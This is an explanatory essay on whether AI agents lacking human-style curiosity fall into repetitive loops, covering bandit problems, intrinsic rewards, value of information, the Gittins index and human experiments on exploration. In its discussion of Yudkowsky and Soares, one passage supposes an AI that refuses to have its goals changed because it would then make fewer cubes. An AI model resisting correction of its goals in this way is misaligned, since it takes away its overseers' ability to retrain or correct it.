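# Whether AI systems without human-style curiosity get stuck in loops, and how objectives shape exploration

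## What is meant by exploration, curiosity and getting stuck

An AI system that learns by acting has to divide its time between actions it already knows work and actions that might work better. Trying the uncertain ones is called exploration. People explore for many reasons, including curiosity about what they do not understand and boredom with what they have done too often. An AI system need not have either feeling. Both mathematics and experiments are needed to work out whether it would therefore end up repeating itself, and what in its goals or training would prevent that.

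In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) discuss a popular question about whether a system can really count as intelligent if it "stays stuck in ruts, or refuses to explore and learn". People who ask this are usually hopeful, inferring that a superintelligence would have to value novelty and variety and would want a future with plenty of both. Yudkowsky and Soares accept one premise of this inference, that a capable system must explore, but reject the other, that a system which explores must care about novelty for its own sake.

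### Agents, rewards and policies

In this field, an agent is any system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts on it, such as a program playing a video game, a robot, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. The agent receives a reward, a number its designers chose to represent how well things are going. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick the next action based on what it has observed. Reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that adjust a policy to increase the total reward the agent collects.

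Exploration matters because a reward gives information only about the action the agent took, not about the actions it passed over. A learner that is given the right answer after every mistake can learn without experimenting, but an agent that gets only a reward has to try an action, or something informative about it, to find out how good the action is.

Exploration means acting to learn about options whose worth is uncertain, at the expense of some immediate reward. Exploitation means taking the option that looks best on present evidence. A diner exploits by going back to a favourite restaurant and explores by risking a bad dinner at a new one. A greedy agent always exploits. These terms describe what an agent does, whatever goes on inside it, and they apply both during and after training. A system whose policy no longer changes can still spend its first few moves in a strange situation finding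 out how things work there.

### What the word curiosity covers

Much of the disagreement about whether machines need curiosity comes from using one word for several things. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares (2023) lists three that he often sees people conflate. The first is curiosity as "something Fun, that we care about for its own sake". The second is curiosity as a drive that evolution used to produce certain adaptive behaviours in humans. The third is curiosity as "a series of behaviors that are useful (in certain contexts)" for working out how the world is, such as noticing a surprise and staying with it until an explanation turns up.

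Soares argues that an AI that achieves difficult things will probably need these behaviours, but that this does not imply it will value discovery as an end, and he suspects that it will not. He makes the same argument about survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to avoid being run over. Fear of death could make it do so, but it could also work out that it cannot fetch coffee if it is wrecked, and then discard plans that involve walking in front of trucks.

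People can explore without being driven by curiosity. Someone whose boiler has failed may read a dull manual from cover to cover only to get the heat back on. A raccoon fiddling with a sealed container, an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, explores and also seems driven to do so. Approving of curiosity, in oneself or in the raccoon, takes further mental machinery, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect that machinery in a mind built differently from a human one.

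Psychologists have drawn part of this distinction since the 1950s. *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* reviews the work of Daniel Berlyne, who treated curiosity as a motive that produces exploratory behaviour. He also distinguished exploration aimed at resolving a particular uncertainty from exploration that starts in boredom and seeks anything new. Researchers still define curiosity in different ways. *Curiosity Is Contagious* defines it broadly as a drive state for information, while *Metacognition of curiosity* restricts it to wanting information that brings no immediate tangible benefit. An AI agent with any built-in drive to seek information might count as curious under the broad definition, but the narrow one excludes an agent that looks things up only for an immediate benefit.

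"Human-style curiosity" here means the felt wish to find things out, enjoyed and valued for its own sake. Engineers can build a drive that functions like curiosity, without claiming that the system feels anything, by adding an intrinsic reward. This is extra reward, on top of the task's own, for encountering something new, surprising or learnable. An agent with neither the feeling nor the extra reward might still explore because of the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do by its own goal if it learns something before deciding.

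### Kinds of repetition

Like "curiosity", "getting stuck" is an imprecise term. A system can repeat itself for different reasons, and a fix for one may not help with another.

Lock-in is repetition that persists because the agent never gathers the evidence that something else is better. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems present evidence that a significant fraction of London Underground passengers were not travelling by their best route. A strike forced many passengers to try other routes, and the change in behaviour lasted after it ended. The effect was stronger for people living where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that bad information was a cause. Larcom and colleagues doubt that the time and effort of searching alone can explain the poor routes. The strike kept these commuters off their usual routes long enough for them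 to see an alternative, without their having to become more curious.

A reward loop is repetition that persists because the objective rewards it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a drug that makes a person feel delighted whenever, and only when, they open a car door. Such a person might stand in the drive opening and closing the door and never get to the shops, despite knowing where they are. Learning more about the shops would not help, because nothing the person could learn would make opening the door less delightful.

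A copying loop is repetition that persists because text already in a language model's context makes the same text more likely. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next, and its context is the text it predicts from, including what it has just written. You can produce a crude version of this loop on a phone by repeatedly accepting the keyboard's suggested next word. The sentence often wanders for a while, returns to a phrase it has already used, and then keeps repeating the same words. This repetition involves no undiscovered better option and no reward.

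So a missing urge to explore is a plausible cause of lock-in, but a much less plausible cause of other kinds of repetition. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what would make the repetition stop. Lock-in ends when the agent learns about the alternatives, a reward loop ends when the objective changes, and a copying loop ends when the text in the context changes. Real systems can mix these, and the cause isn't obvious from a transcript of an agent repeating the same action.

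Whether repetition counts as unproductive depends on whose goal it is judged by. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and cannot calculate the best recipe in advance. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them to try every plausible kind of cheesecake once. When the expected gains from further trials became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. A human would find this unbearable, but the plan is optimal for the superintelligence's goal, provided (as they stipulate) that its tastes don't change and include no penalty for monotony. It starts repeating itself only after exploring thoroughly, and more curiosity would have left it with less of the best cheesecake to eat.

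The commuter on the wrong line is different because he is failing by his own standard. Lock-in is usually this kind of failure. A reward loop typically satisfies the objective as written but fails by the standard of whoever wrote it.

### Two levers

Lock-in can happen with as few as two levers. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, lever B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and each gives nothing otherwise. A greedy agent that doesn't know these probabilities tries each lever once, then always pulls the one with the higher average reward so far, choosing at random if the averages are equal. Its later choices depend heavily on the first two pulls.

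| First pull of A | First pull of B | Chance | What the greedy agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | fails | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | pulls A for ever |
| fails | pays | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | pulls B for ever |
| pays | pays | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | switches between them for a time, and may settle on either |
| fails | fails | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | pulls at random until one pays, then stays with that one |

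In the first row, B's average is 0 after its one failure. A has paid at least once, so its average can fall towards 0.6 but never reach 0. The agent compares the two averages before every pull and always finds A's higher, so it never gives B the second try that would begin to correct B's average. This loses an average of 0.2 payouts a pull, or about 200 over a thousand pulls, and the loss keeps growing at that rate for as long as the agent runs.

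This is a standard example of a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives the general form, in which the better lever returns 0, the other returns 1, and the greedy rule is stuck permanently. With the chances used here, the probability of this is 0.12, but the greedy rule can also get stuck on A in other ways. If both levers fail at first, A is the first to pay with chance 3/7, which adds about 0.03. If both pay at first, B may fail on its second pull (chance 0.2) and drop to an average of one half, while A's average stays above one half forever (chance 1/3), which adds another 0.03. At least 18 runs in 100 therefore end on the worse lever.

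A greedy learner can still get stuck if it has a few more free tries at the start. With five tries of each lever, B would have to fail all five times to reproduce the first row, which happens about once in 3,000 runs. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem et al., 2023) states more generally that the chance of every first try failing shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. But the learner also gets stuck if B's average is above zero, as long as it falls below A's and stays there. The paper cites proofs that greedy learners fail with substantial probability even when they start with many samples.

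The agent stays on A because its evidence fits two different worlds. In the real one, A yields 0.6 and B yields 0.8. In the other, A yields 0.6 and B yields 0.3, so always pulling A would be right. The agent can't tell these worlds apart by pulling A, however often it does so. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) call the second world a decoy. They prove that, when the set of possible worlds is finite, a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each lever has a positive chance of staying on the wrong lever for ever if a decoy exists, and that its average loss per pull shrinks towards zero if none does.

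The result also covers cases in which greed is harmless. Suppose the agent knew beforehand that the two chances add up to 1.4. Once its estimate for A settled near 0.6, it would infer that B's chance is about 0.8 and switch without having explored on purpose. Greedy learners can also do well when the situation keeps changing with enough variety and what they learn in one situation carries over to others. Slivkins and colleagues give these successes little weight, pointing out that any reasonable method would succeed in the problems without decoys.

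Where a decoy does exist, even crude exploration is enough to escape it, without anything resembling curiosity. An agent that followed the greedy rule but pulled a random lever once in every hundred pulls would keep sampling B, and eventually B's average would overtake A's for good. From then on, the agent would lose an average of about 0.001 per pull to its occasional random pulls of A, compared with 0.2 before.

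Learners can explore a little and still give up on the better option. Banihashem and colleagues study a long line of users who each get a short run of lever pulls, with a small penalty for each pull. Each user sees everything that happened to earlier users and explores exactly as much as is worthwhile within their own run. The researchers prove that for any fixed run length, there is a positive chance that the users collectively give up on the better lever after a limited number of tries, because each user stops exploring once the benefit would go to someone else.

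### Three views of the cure

People disagree about what would keep a capable AI system out of this kind of trap, and the main positions all appear in Soares's essay and the replies beneath it. Soares argues that a mind capable of pursuing difficult goals will do the exploring those goals require, without a separate drive. One commenter argues that powerful minds will have curiosity drives by default, because a drive is an effective way for a system to improve before it is clever enough to plan its own exploring. Another argues that exploration is a learned skill like any other, which training on reward will produce only in environments where exploring increases reward.

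## The view that a learner needs a drive to explore

Supporters of a built-in drive to explore argue that an agent that learns by acting gets only the experience its own actions lead to, so what it believes now affects what evidence it will have later. By contrast, a program that learns to recognise birds from labelled photographs gets the same photographs however badly it does. If the agent pursues only the rewards it already knows how to get, it keeps returning to familiar situations and gathering more data about them. Its model of the world (whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions) stays poor for unfamiliar situations, and ordinary experience won't expose the errors because the agent doesn't enter those situations. They conclude that the agent needs something other than known rewards to make it explore.

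The greedy agent that never went back to lever B is a small example of this. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that such an agent may give up a lot, because trying a neglected action once could bring more reward on every later visit if the action turned out to be good.

The last step of the argument is the most open to dispute. Even if known reward isn't enough to make a learner explore, several things besides a drive could be, and the simplest is chance.

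### Why random trial is too weak

In the two-lever problem, one random pull in a hundred was enough to escape lock-in, because a single pull of the neglected lever was informative by itself. Suppose instead that the agent gets a reward only after 20 right choices in a row, each between two actions, and that any wrong choice ends the attempt. This is an extreme case of sparse reward, where reward arrives only after a long sequence of right actions. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a chain of this kind to show the problem. Until the agent first reaches the end, everything it has tried has given it zero reward, so no action looks better than any other and it can only choose at random.

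The chance of making N right choices in a row is then 1 in 2^N, and the agent needs 2^N attempts on average. For N = 20 that is 1,048,576 attempts, or about twelve days at one attempt per second. For N = 30 it would take about 34 years.

An agent that keeps track of what it has tried does far better. It repeats the choices that kept earlier attempts going and guesses when it reaches a new position. If the guess ends the attempt, it picks the other action next time. It will guess wrong at about ten of the twenty positions and lose one attempt each time, so it should reach the reward on about the eleventh attempt and can't need more than 21. A small intrinsic reward for reaching new positions can produce this behaviour, since it gives the agent something to learn from long before the twentieth choice.

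Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for exploration in which the agent considers both what an action will reveal immediately and how it will position the agent to learn more later. Their example is a diver who starts at the top left of an N-by-N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest at the bottom right is equally likely to hold treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, and the steps towards it reduce the total reward by 0.01. The diver also has to discover which of two actions means "right" in each cell.

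| How the diver explores | What happens | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected reward in the present attempt | Avoids the chest, which is worth 0 on average and costs something to reach | May never learn |
| Does the same, with random actions mixed in | Reaches the chest only by luck | Grows as 2^N |
| Explores only for immediate information | Stops heading right once the first cell has nothing left to teach | May never learn |
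| Assumes treasure until proved wrong | Heads right whenever it knows how | At most N |
| Draws a plausible guess before each attempt and acts on it | Heads right on about half the attempts | About 2N at most |

With N = 50, the random method needs over a quadrillion attempts and the optimistic one needs no more than 50.

The third row is a problem for simple versions of the drive view. A diver curious only about the next step would also give up on the chest. A drive helps here only if it feeds into planning, so that the agent accepts dull or penalized steps to reach a later discovery. In *Knowledge and surprise*, a lecture on curiosity, the philosopher Nagel (2023) points out that reinforcement learning can do this if surprise counts as reward. The agent then learns to pass up small surprises now for actions that may bring larger ones later.

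However, neither of the successful divers in the table gets any reward for information. One is optimistic about what it doesn't know and the other acts on guesses, and both are otherwise greedy. The example is therefore strong evidence for directed, far-sighted exploration but weaker evidence for a drive. In principle, the diver could also work out that one trip to the chest, at a penalty of 0.01, might improve every later attempt. Osband and colleagues note that doing this kind of calculation perfectly becomes intractable in problems of practical interest, so substitutes that take less computation may be useful, and a drive may be one of them.

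How much a learner needs a drive to explore depends on how sparse its rewards are. Nagel accepts that a completely incurious agent can gain knowledge, and gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program rewarded only for winning. But chess players can see the whole board, and a game lasts about 40 moves a side. Animals see only part of their surroundings and may go a long time between meals. Some video games are more like that than like chess. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, by an estimate Nagel cites, random play earns its first reward about once in 500,000 attempts.

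### Rewarding progress in prediction

The designer of an agent with a drive to explore has to decide what the drive should reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with first suggesting that engineers could imitate curiosity by keeping the standard learning procedure and changing the reward. In his 1991 proposal for "curiosity and boredom", one part of the agent learns to predict what it will observe, and another part chooses actions and earns reward where the predictions fail, so the agent seeks out what it cannot yet predict. As its predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on, which corresponds to boredom.

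Rewarding error has a flaw, because some things never become predictable. After a million tosses of a fair coin, the best possible predictor is still wrong half the time, and an agent that earns reward for its errors could go on tossing for ever. Schmidhuber's later theory, which he sets out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), rewards improvement instead. The quantity is now usually called learning progress, and in its simplest form it is

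learning progress = (old model's error on some data) − (updated model's error on the same data).

The coin gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A lamp that is always on gives 0 − 0 = 0 once the agent has learned that it stays on. If a tune has a pattern the agent is starting to learn, and practice reduces its errors from 40 notes in 100 to 25, the reward is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, and the agent keeps earning reward until it has mastered the tune. Both errors have to be measured on the same data, or the agent could earn reward just by switching from something hard to something easy.

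Schmidhuber describes the same idea as compression. A learner that finds a regularity can store its observations in less space, and the space saved measures how much it has discovered. One of his examples is general relativity, which compactly explained many observations that had deviated from Newton's predictions. On this account, a screen of white noise is as boring as a dark room, because the learner can't get any better at compressing either one.

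Learning progress is only one candidate for this drive. Nagel refers to a partial taxonomy of artificial curiosity that Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan published in 2007, and researchers have added to the list since. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) tested simulated agents with six different intrinsic rewards in many small artificial environments. With few exceptions, information gain was the best reward for discovering every location and for building an accurate model. It is closely related to learning progress and measures how much each observation changes the agent's model. Novelty, which rewards visits to rarely visited places, was best for spreading visits evenly. The rankings depended heavily on the environment, although a mixture of information gain and novelty was close to the best throughout. So even if a learner needs a drive, the right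 one depends on its environment and the purpose of its exploration.

### When the best reward differs from the goal

Singh and colleagues explain why it can help to reward an agent for something other than what its designer wants. Oudeyer and Kaplan had stressed that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, whether they come from food or novelty, so the source of a reward can't distinguish curiosity from hunger. Singh and colleagues ask instead which rewards would lead a given learner to do well.

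Their definition takes a particular agent, a range of environments it might face, and a measure F of how well its whole lifetime went by the designer's standard (or, for evolution, by reproductive success). Each candidate reward function r leads the agent to learn differently and so to have a different lifetime, h. The optimal reward is the r that gives the highest average F(h) over those environments. The candidates always include a reward that copies F, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that one. It does better when the agent has too little time, memory or planning ability to find the best behaviour from that reward alone.

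In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps in a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can detect it only from the same square. Once the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The goal is to eat as many worms as possible. The bird learns a model of the grid and always takes the action the model rates best. But the model doesn't track where the bird has recently looked, and it wrongly predicts food where the bird has found it before. Singh and colleagues combined a reward for eating with a reward for doing things the bird had not done recently, and searched for the best weights.

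| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on things not done recently | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for worms, the bird typically got stuck. Averaged over 200 runs, it would have eaten more than fifty times as many worms by moving at random. The best reward put most of its weight on something the designer did not want for its own sake.

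The size of the effect depends heavily on the bird's inability to remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal. A bird that remembered could search the others in turn and might need no extra reward. Singh and colleagues describe compensating for an agent's limits as a major function of intrinsic reward. They also quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understands how its world works does best if it values only the final goal. So the argument for a drive to explore is strong for limited learners but weakens as they improve.

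The best reward function doesn't have to resemble curiosity, either. In a second experiment, with food in closed boxes, the best one rewarded the agent for opening boxes. Even the best one based only on eating made the agent explore efficiently, because it gave a small negative reward whenever the agent was hungry. The agent's value estimates all started close to zero, so a place where it found no food soon looked worse than places it hadn't tried.

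### How a beginner gets started

A commenter on Soares's essay expects powerful minds to have curiosity drives. The commenter grants that a superintelligence could plan to behave curiously whenever that served its goals, but asks how a system becomes superintelligent in the first place. Planning an investigation requires some idea of what there is to find out and what the answer would be worth, which a beginner lacks. A curiosity drive adds to the beginner's reward signal and lets it build up its models and abilities through free play, before its real goal is within reach. On this view, the makers of a powerful mind would have to put a lot of effort into leaving such a drive out.

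Animals fit this account well. Singh and colleagues, like Nagel, cite Berlyne's observation that animals start exploring too early in life to have learned it by association with food or safety. Animals also sometimes explore before meeting more urgent needs. In a 1925 experiment that Nagel describes, rats that had gone 24 hours without food came back to cages with fresh bedding and explored it before they ate.

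Still, unlike a newborn rat, an artificial learner may not have to collect all its own data, since it can learn from what people have already written. And even if a system needs a drive to start learning, it won't necessarily value discovery once it is trained. An engineer can reward novelty during training and then remove the reward, and the habits that remain may or may not include seeking novelty.

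Training can produce a drive to explore, much as evolution produced curiosity in animals without itself being curious. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to supply an agent's intrinsic reward, judging the network only by how much task reward the agent collected over its lifetime. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 attempts and moved for the next. Each lifetime started with a fresh agent, so the only knowledge carried over was in the learned reward. Zheng and colleagues found that a reward for seeking information can emerge if it is useful for the tasks. This supports the commenter's prediction that capable learners will tend to acquire drives, but it also means that designers don't have to build them in.

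### People as a test case

People have this drive, so they offer some evidence of how well it works. They clearly explore without calculating the benefits. In an experiment by Hsee and Ruan that Nagel recounts, people waited in a room with 30 trick pens. Ten had a red sticker and always gave a mild electric shock, ten had a green one and never did, and ten had a yellow one and might or might not. The participants clicked more yellow pens than red and green combined, though all they could learn was whether a particular pen would hurt. Human curiosity also seems to follow something like learning progress. People say they are most curious about trivia questions when they are moderately confident of the answer, and infants look longest at moderately unpredictable events.

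Boredom may be part of the same mechanism. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, by Geana and colleagues, reports three experiments that varied how much information a task offered. Participants were more bored when there was little useful information, and the more bored they were, the more they explored. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, propose that boredom signals the value of exploring, meaning how much a person's later choices would improve from what they might learn elsewhere. If so, a machine could in principle estimate that value without feeling anything.

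Yet people who feel curiosity and boredom still get stuck, as the London commuters did. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, define a learning trap as a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. They studied traps that arise from selective attention, in which a person settles on one feature of a situation and stops noticing others that matter. People consistently fell into these traps, even when the researchers tried interventions they had expected to help.

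In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) adapted this work into a game. Players saw 16 wooden blocks one at a time, each with spots or stripes in black or white, and could put each block on a machine or put it away. On the machine, three of the four types earned a star, and the fourth, white stripes for example, lost the player two. A player who put a block away learned nothing about it. Someone who saw a white striped block fail could therefore wrongly conclude that all white blocks were bad, and never find out that white spotted ones earned stars.

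Most of the 42 adults fell into it. They tried only 59% of the good blocks, and did no better by the end than at the start. Afterwards, 10% sorted all four types correctly, while 69% followed a simpler rule that wrongly rejected one of the good types. In a second study, 64 children aged four to seven tried 84% of the good blocks, and 70% of them learned the right rule. The 70% figure overstates how well the children learned, because Liquin and Gopnik had left out another 31 whose answers contradicted what they had seen. In a third study, they kept such children in, and the children again explored more and learned better than adults.

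In the third study, children and adults both expected a block resembling a bad one to be bad too, but the children were more willing to try it anyway. In a fourth study, children learned like adults when they saw the kind of evidence adults usually gather, and vice versa. The two groups seem to have differed more in how much they wanted evidence than in how they reasoned from it. This is good evidence for the drive view, since a stronger drive to explore led to fewer false beliefs.

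The children's greater exploration did not lead to more reward. Children in the second study finished with an average of 9.41 stickers, which they earned instead of stars, and adults in the first finished with an average of 9.64 stars. Perfect play would have earned 16. The adults' caution may even have been sensible in such a short game. A player who first meets a doubtful type of block will see four blocks of that type. If the type is good, trying it gains four stars in total, and if it is bad, one trial loses two, so a trial is worthwhile only if the chance of a good type is above one in three. An adult who was more than two-thirds sure that white blocks were bad was right to leave them alone. With a hundred such blocks to come, a chance of about 2% would have justified a try.

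## The view that exploring follows from having a goal

A player in Liquin and Gopnik's game who wants only stars can work out when to try a block they are unsure about, without caring what the block does. The second view of the cure generalises from cases like this and holds that any sufficiently capable agent with a goal will explore, because information helps it reach the goal. The agent will keep exploring, on this view, as long as the benefit of the information outweighs the downside of getting it.

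Yudkowsky made this argument in 2009 about an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would use some of its resources to look for better ways to make them and the rest to apply the best method found so far. It would search less as it found fewer improvements. He argued that humans evolved to explore through boredom, and that an ideal agent has other ways to explore.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that a mind could explore without enjoying discovery, by estimating how useful a piece of information would be and seeking it when it is worth the effort. The paper describes the opposing argument as a false dilemma because it leaves out this option. People who think a superintelligence must feel curious tend to imagine only two kinds of mind, one that enjoys discovery and one that never tries to find out what it doesn't know. If those were the only options, a capable mind would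 surely pick the first, since the second might die because of something it never learned.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such a mind would have no reason to take up curiosity later. A chess player protects pawns when that helps to win the game, and would probably play worse after becoming fond of pawns for their own sake. Similarly, an agent that already investigates whenever that serves its goals would gain nothing from a love of investigating, and might waste time on useless puzzles. They also suggest that an AI that started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation, unless it already preferred the emotional way of doing things. That exception is needed because, by their own reasoning, an AI that wants titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, since there would then be fewer cubes. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake could refuse to give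 that up on the same grounds.

### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information has an exact definition. Let *a* be an action, U a measure of how well things go by the agent's goal, and X the answer to some question. E stands for an average weighted by the agent's probabilities. Then

value of information = E[ max over *a* of E(U | *a*, X) ] − max over *a* of E(U | *a*).

The first term is the best the agent can expect if it hears the answer before choosing, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the best it can expect if it chooses now. Before subtracting what the agent gives up to find out, the difference can't be negative, because the agent could always ignore the answer. It is zero if no possible answer would change what the agent does. So an agent that cared only about its comfort would have left the trick pens alone, because clicking none of them was the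 safest choice whatever the yellow ones did.

Suppose an agent knows a lever that pays 0.6 a pull. An unfamiliar lever next to it either pays 1 every time, with chance 0.3, or never pays. One pull of the unfamiliar lever brings 0.3 on average, so testing it costs 0.3 in lost reward. After the test the agent knows which kind of lever it has. With chance 0.3 it goes on to earn 1 a pull, and with chance 0.7 it returns to the known lever and earns 0.6. The average is

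0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72,

which is 0.12 more than 0.6 for every pull after the test. Two later pulls would gain 0.24 and three would gain 0.36, so the test is worth making if at least three pulls follow. A greedy agent with the same beliefs would never make it, because 0.3 is less than 0.6.

Many agents have no fixed number of pulls ahead of them, and weigh the future with a discount factor instead. This is a number from 0 to 1, written γ, that sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to this one's. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, two steps away for 0.81, and so on. The later gains from the test then add up to

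0.12 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.12 × γ / (1 − γ),

which exceeds the cost of 0.3 when γ is above about 0.71.

How much an agent explores therefore depends on how far ahead it looks as well as on its goal. If the chance that the unfamiliar lever pays were only 1 in 100, testing it would lose an average of 0.59 and gain an average of 0.004 on each later pull. Testing would then be worthwhile only for an agent that looks at least 148 pulls ahead.

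The superintelligence that eats cheesecake is an extreme case. Using up one galaxy in a billion on tasting is worthwhile if it improves the cheesecake made from the rest by more than about one part in a billion. The superintelligence doesn't have to taste everything, because it can rule out sugar cubes by thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it would meanwhile explore every technology with the slightest chance of helping, so they don't expect it to stagnate for lack of ideas.

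### The Gittins index

Several unfamiliar levers make the problem much harder, because testing one delays testing the others. With ten levers and a hundred possible records of wins and losses for each, an agent would have to plan for 100^10, or 10^20, combinations. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found a way to avoid this when the levers are independent, meaning that pulling one neither changes the others nor reveals anything about them.

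A lever's Gittins index is the fixed payment per step at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the payment from the start and pulling the lever first, with the option to switch to the payment for good at any time. If the payment is higher than the index, the agent takes it straight away, and if it is lower, the agent tries the lever first. The agent calculates the index for each lever separately, pulls the lever with the highest, updates that lever's index based on the result, and repeats. Gittins proved that no other rule earns more on average, provided the agent has no deadline and a constant discount factor.

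Let λ be the index of the unfamiliar lever in the example. Taking the payment forever is worth λ / (1 − γ). Trying the lever gives 1 / (1 − γ) with probability 0.3, and otherwise gives nothing now and the payment from the next step on. Setting the two values equal gives λ = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7γ).

| Discount factor | Gittins index of the unfamiliar lever | Pull it in preference to a lever paying 0.6? |
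|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | No |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 0.60 | Makes no difference |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | Yes |

The lever's expected payout on the next pull is 0.30 in every row. The rest of the index acts like an exploration bonus, but it comes entirely from the task's reward and disappears once the agent knows the lever's expected payout. An observer who saw an agent choose the untested lever at a discount factor of 0.9 might think it liked novelty, though novelty isn't part of its goal.

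Few real problems meet Gittins's conditions. His rule can fail if one lever's results give information about another, if levers change while the agent isn't using them, if switching carries a penalty, or if there is a deadline. His result therefore shows that a goal and a calculation can produce the right amount of exploration when the problem is simple enough for someone to do the calculation.

### Is boredom a universal tool?

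Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's writing, accepts that exploring follows from having a goal but draws a different conclusion. He argues that boredom is a universal instrumental value, meaning that almost any agent will adopt it because it helps with almost any goal. Agents often fail by doing the same thing over and over, and capable agents will notice this. In his example, a gold-mining machine wouldn't get bored of digging holes, but it would get bored of unprofitable research. On his account, nobody needs to program boredom into a machine, and a future run by machines without human-style boredom needn't be dull.

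Yudkowsky replied that the mathematics of exploring and exploiting produces nothing like human boredom. He said people want a steady supply of new experiences even when they have nothing useful left to learn, whereas an ideal agent finds the best option it can and then repeats it. Tyler later argued, in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, that it made little sense to expect such agents to explore first and then move on to tedious exploiting. Learning how to expand through a galaxy, for instance, would take a very long time because the experiments are so large. Another commenter suspected him of confusing the experience of boredom with bored behaviour. Tyler answered that the difference was irrelevant, since the issue was whether creatures with purely instrumental boredom would create a "boring, worthless, valueless future".

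Much of this dispute is about the word "boredom". The gold-mining machine is bored when more information is no longer worth the resources needed to get it, and Yudkowsky agrees that an ideal agent responds to that. He and Tyler disagree about what happens when the useful discoveries run out, and how soon that will be. Tyler has a good point about timing, because the cheesecake example assumes fixed tastes and a limited menu, and a large or changing world could keep an agent learning for much longer. But that only delays the repetition. Both accounts imply that a capable agent won't get stuck early just because it lacks a feeling.

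### How a perfect calculator can settle too early

One pull of the unfamiliar lever revealed everything about it. When a pull gives less conclusive evidence, an agent that calculates perfectly can still settle permanently on the worse lever.

Suppose a good lever gives a reward of 1 on nine pulls in ten and a bad one on one pull in ten. The chance that the unfamiliar lever is good is still 0.3, the known lever still gives 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.95. Pulling the known lever forever is worth 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 in discounted reward. Trying the unfamiliar lever and then playing as well as possible is worth about 13.2, so the agent tries it.

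If the first pull fails, the chance that the lever is good drops to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.66, or about 4.5%.

The lever's expected payout is now only 0.14, so testing it a second time would mean giving up about 0.46 compared with pulling the known lever. Even if that test were certain to reveal the truth, the later gains would be worth only about 0.26. The agent goes back to the known lever and gets no new information about the other one, so its estimate stays at 4.5% and it never tries that lever again.

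A good lever fails on its first pull one time in ten, so when the lever is the better one, the agent abandons it after one pull 10% of the time. The agent may also abandon it later, if failures come to outnumber successes, which raises the total to one in nine, or about 11%.

When the calculating agent misses a good lever, it pulls the worse lever for ever, as the greedy agent did in the first example, but for a different reason. A greedy agent with these beliefs would never have tested the lever, so it would have missed every good one. The calculating agent misses one good lever in nine because further tests would lose more on the bad levers than they recovered on the good ones. If it had been told the truth at the start, without having to test the lever, it would have averaged 13.8. Imperfect knowledge therefore lowers its average by 0.6, while never exploring would lower it by 1.8.

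More patience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gives up only when failures outnumber successes by two, which happens with 1 good lever in 81. A long enough run of bad luck will make the agent quit at any discount factor below 1.

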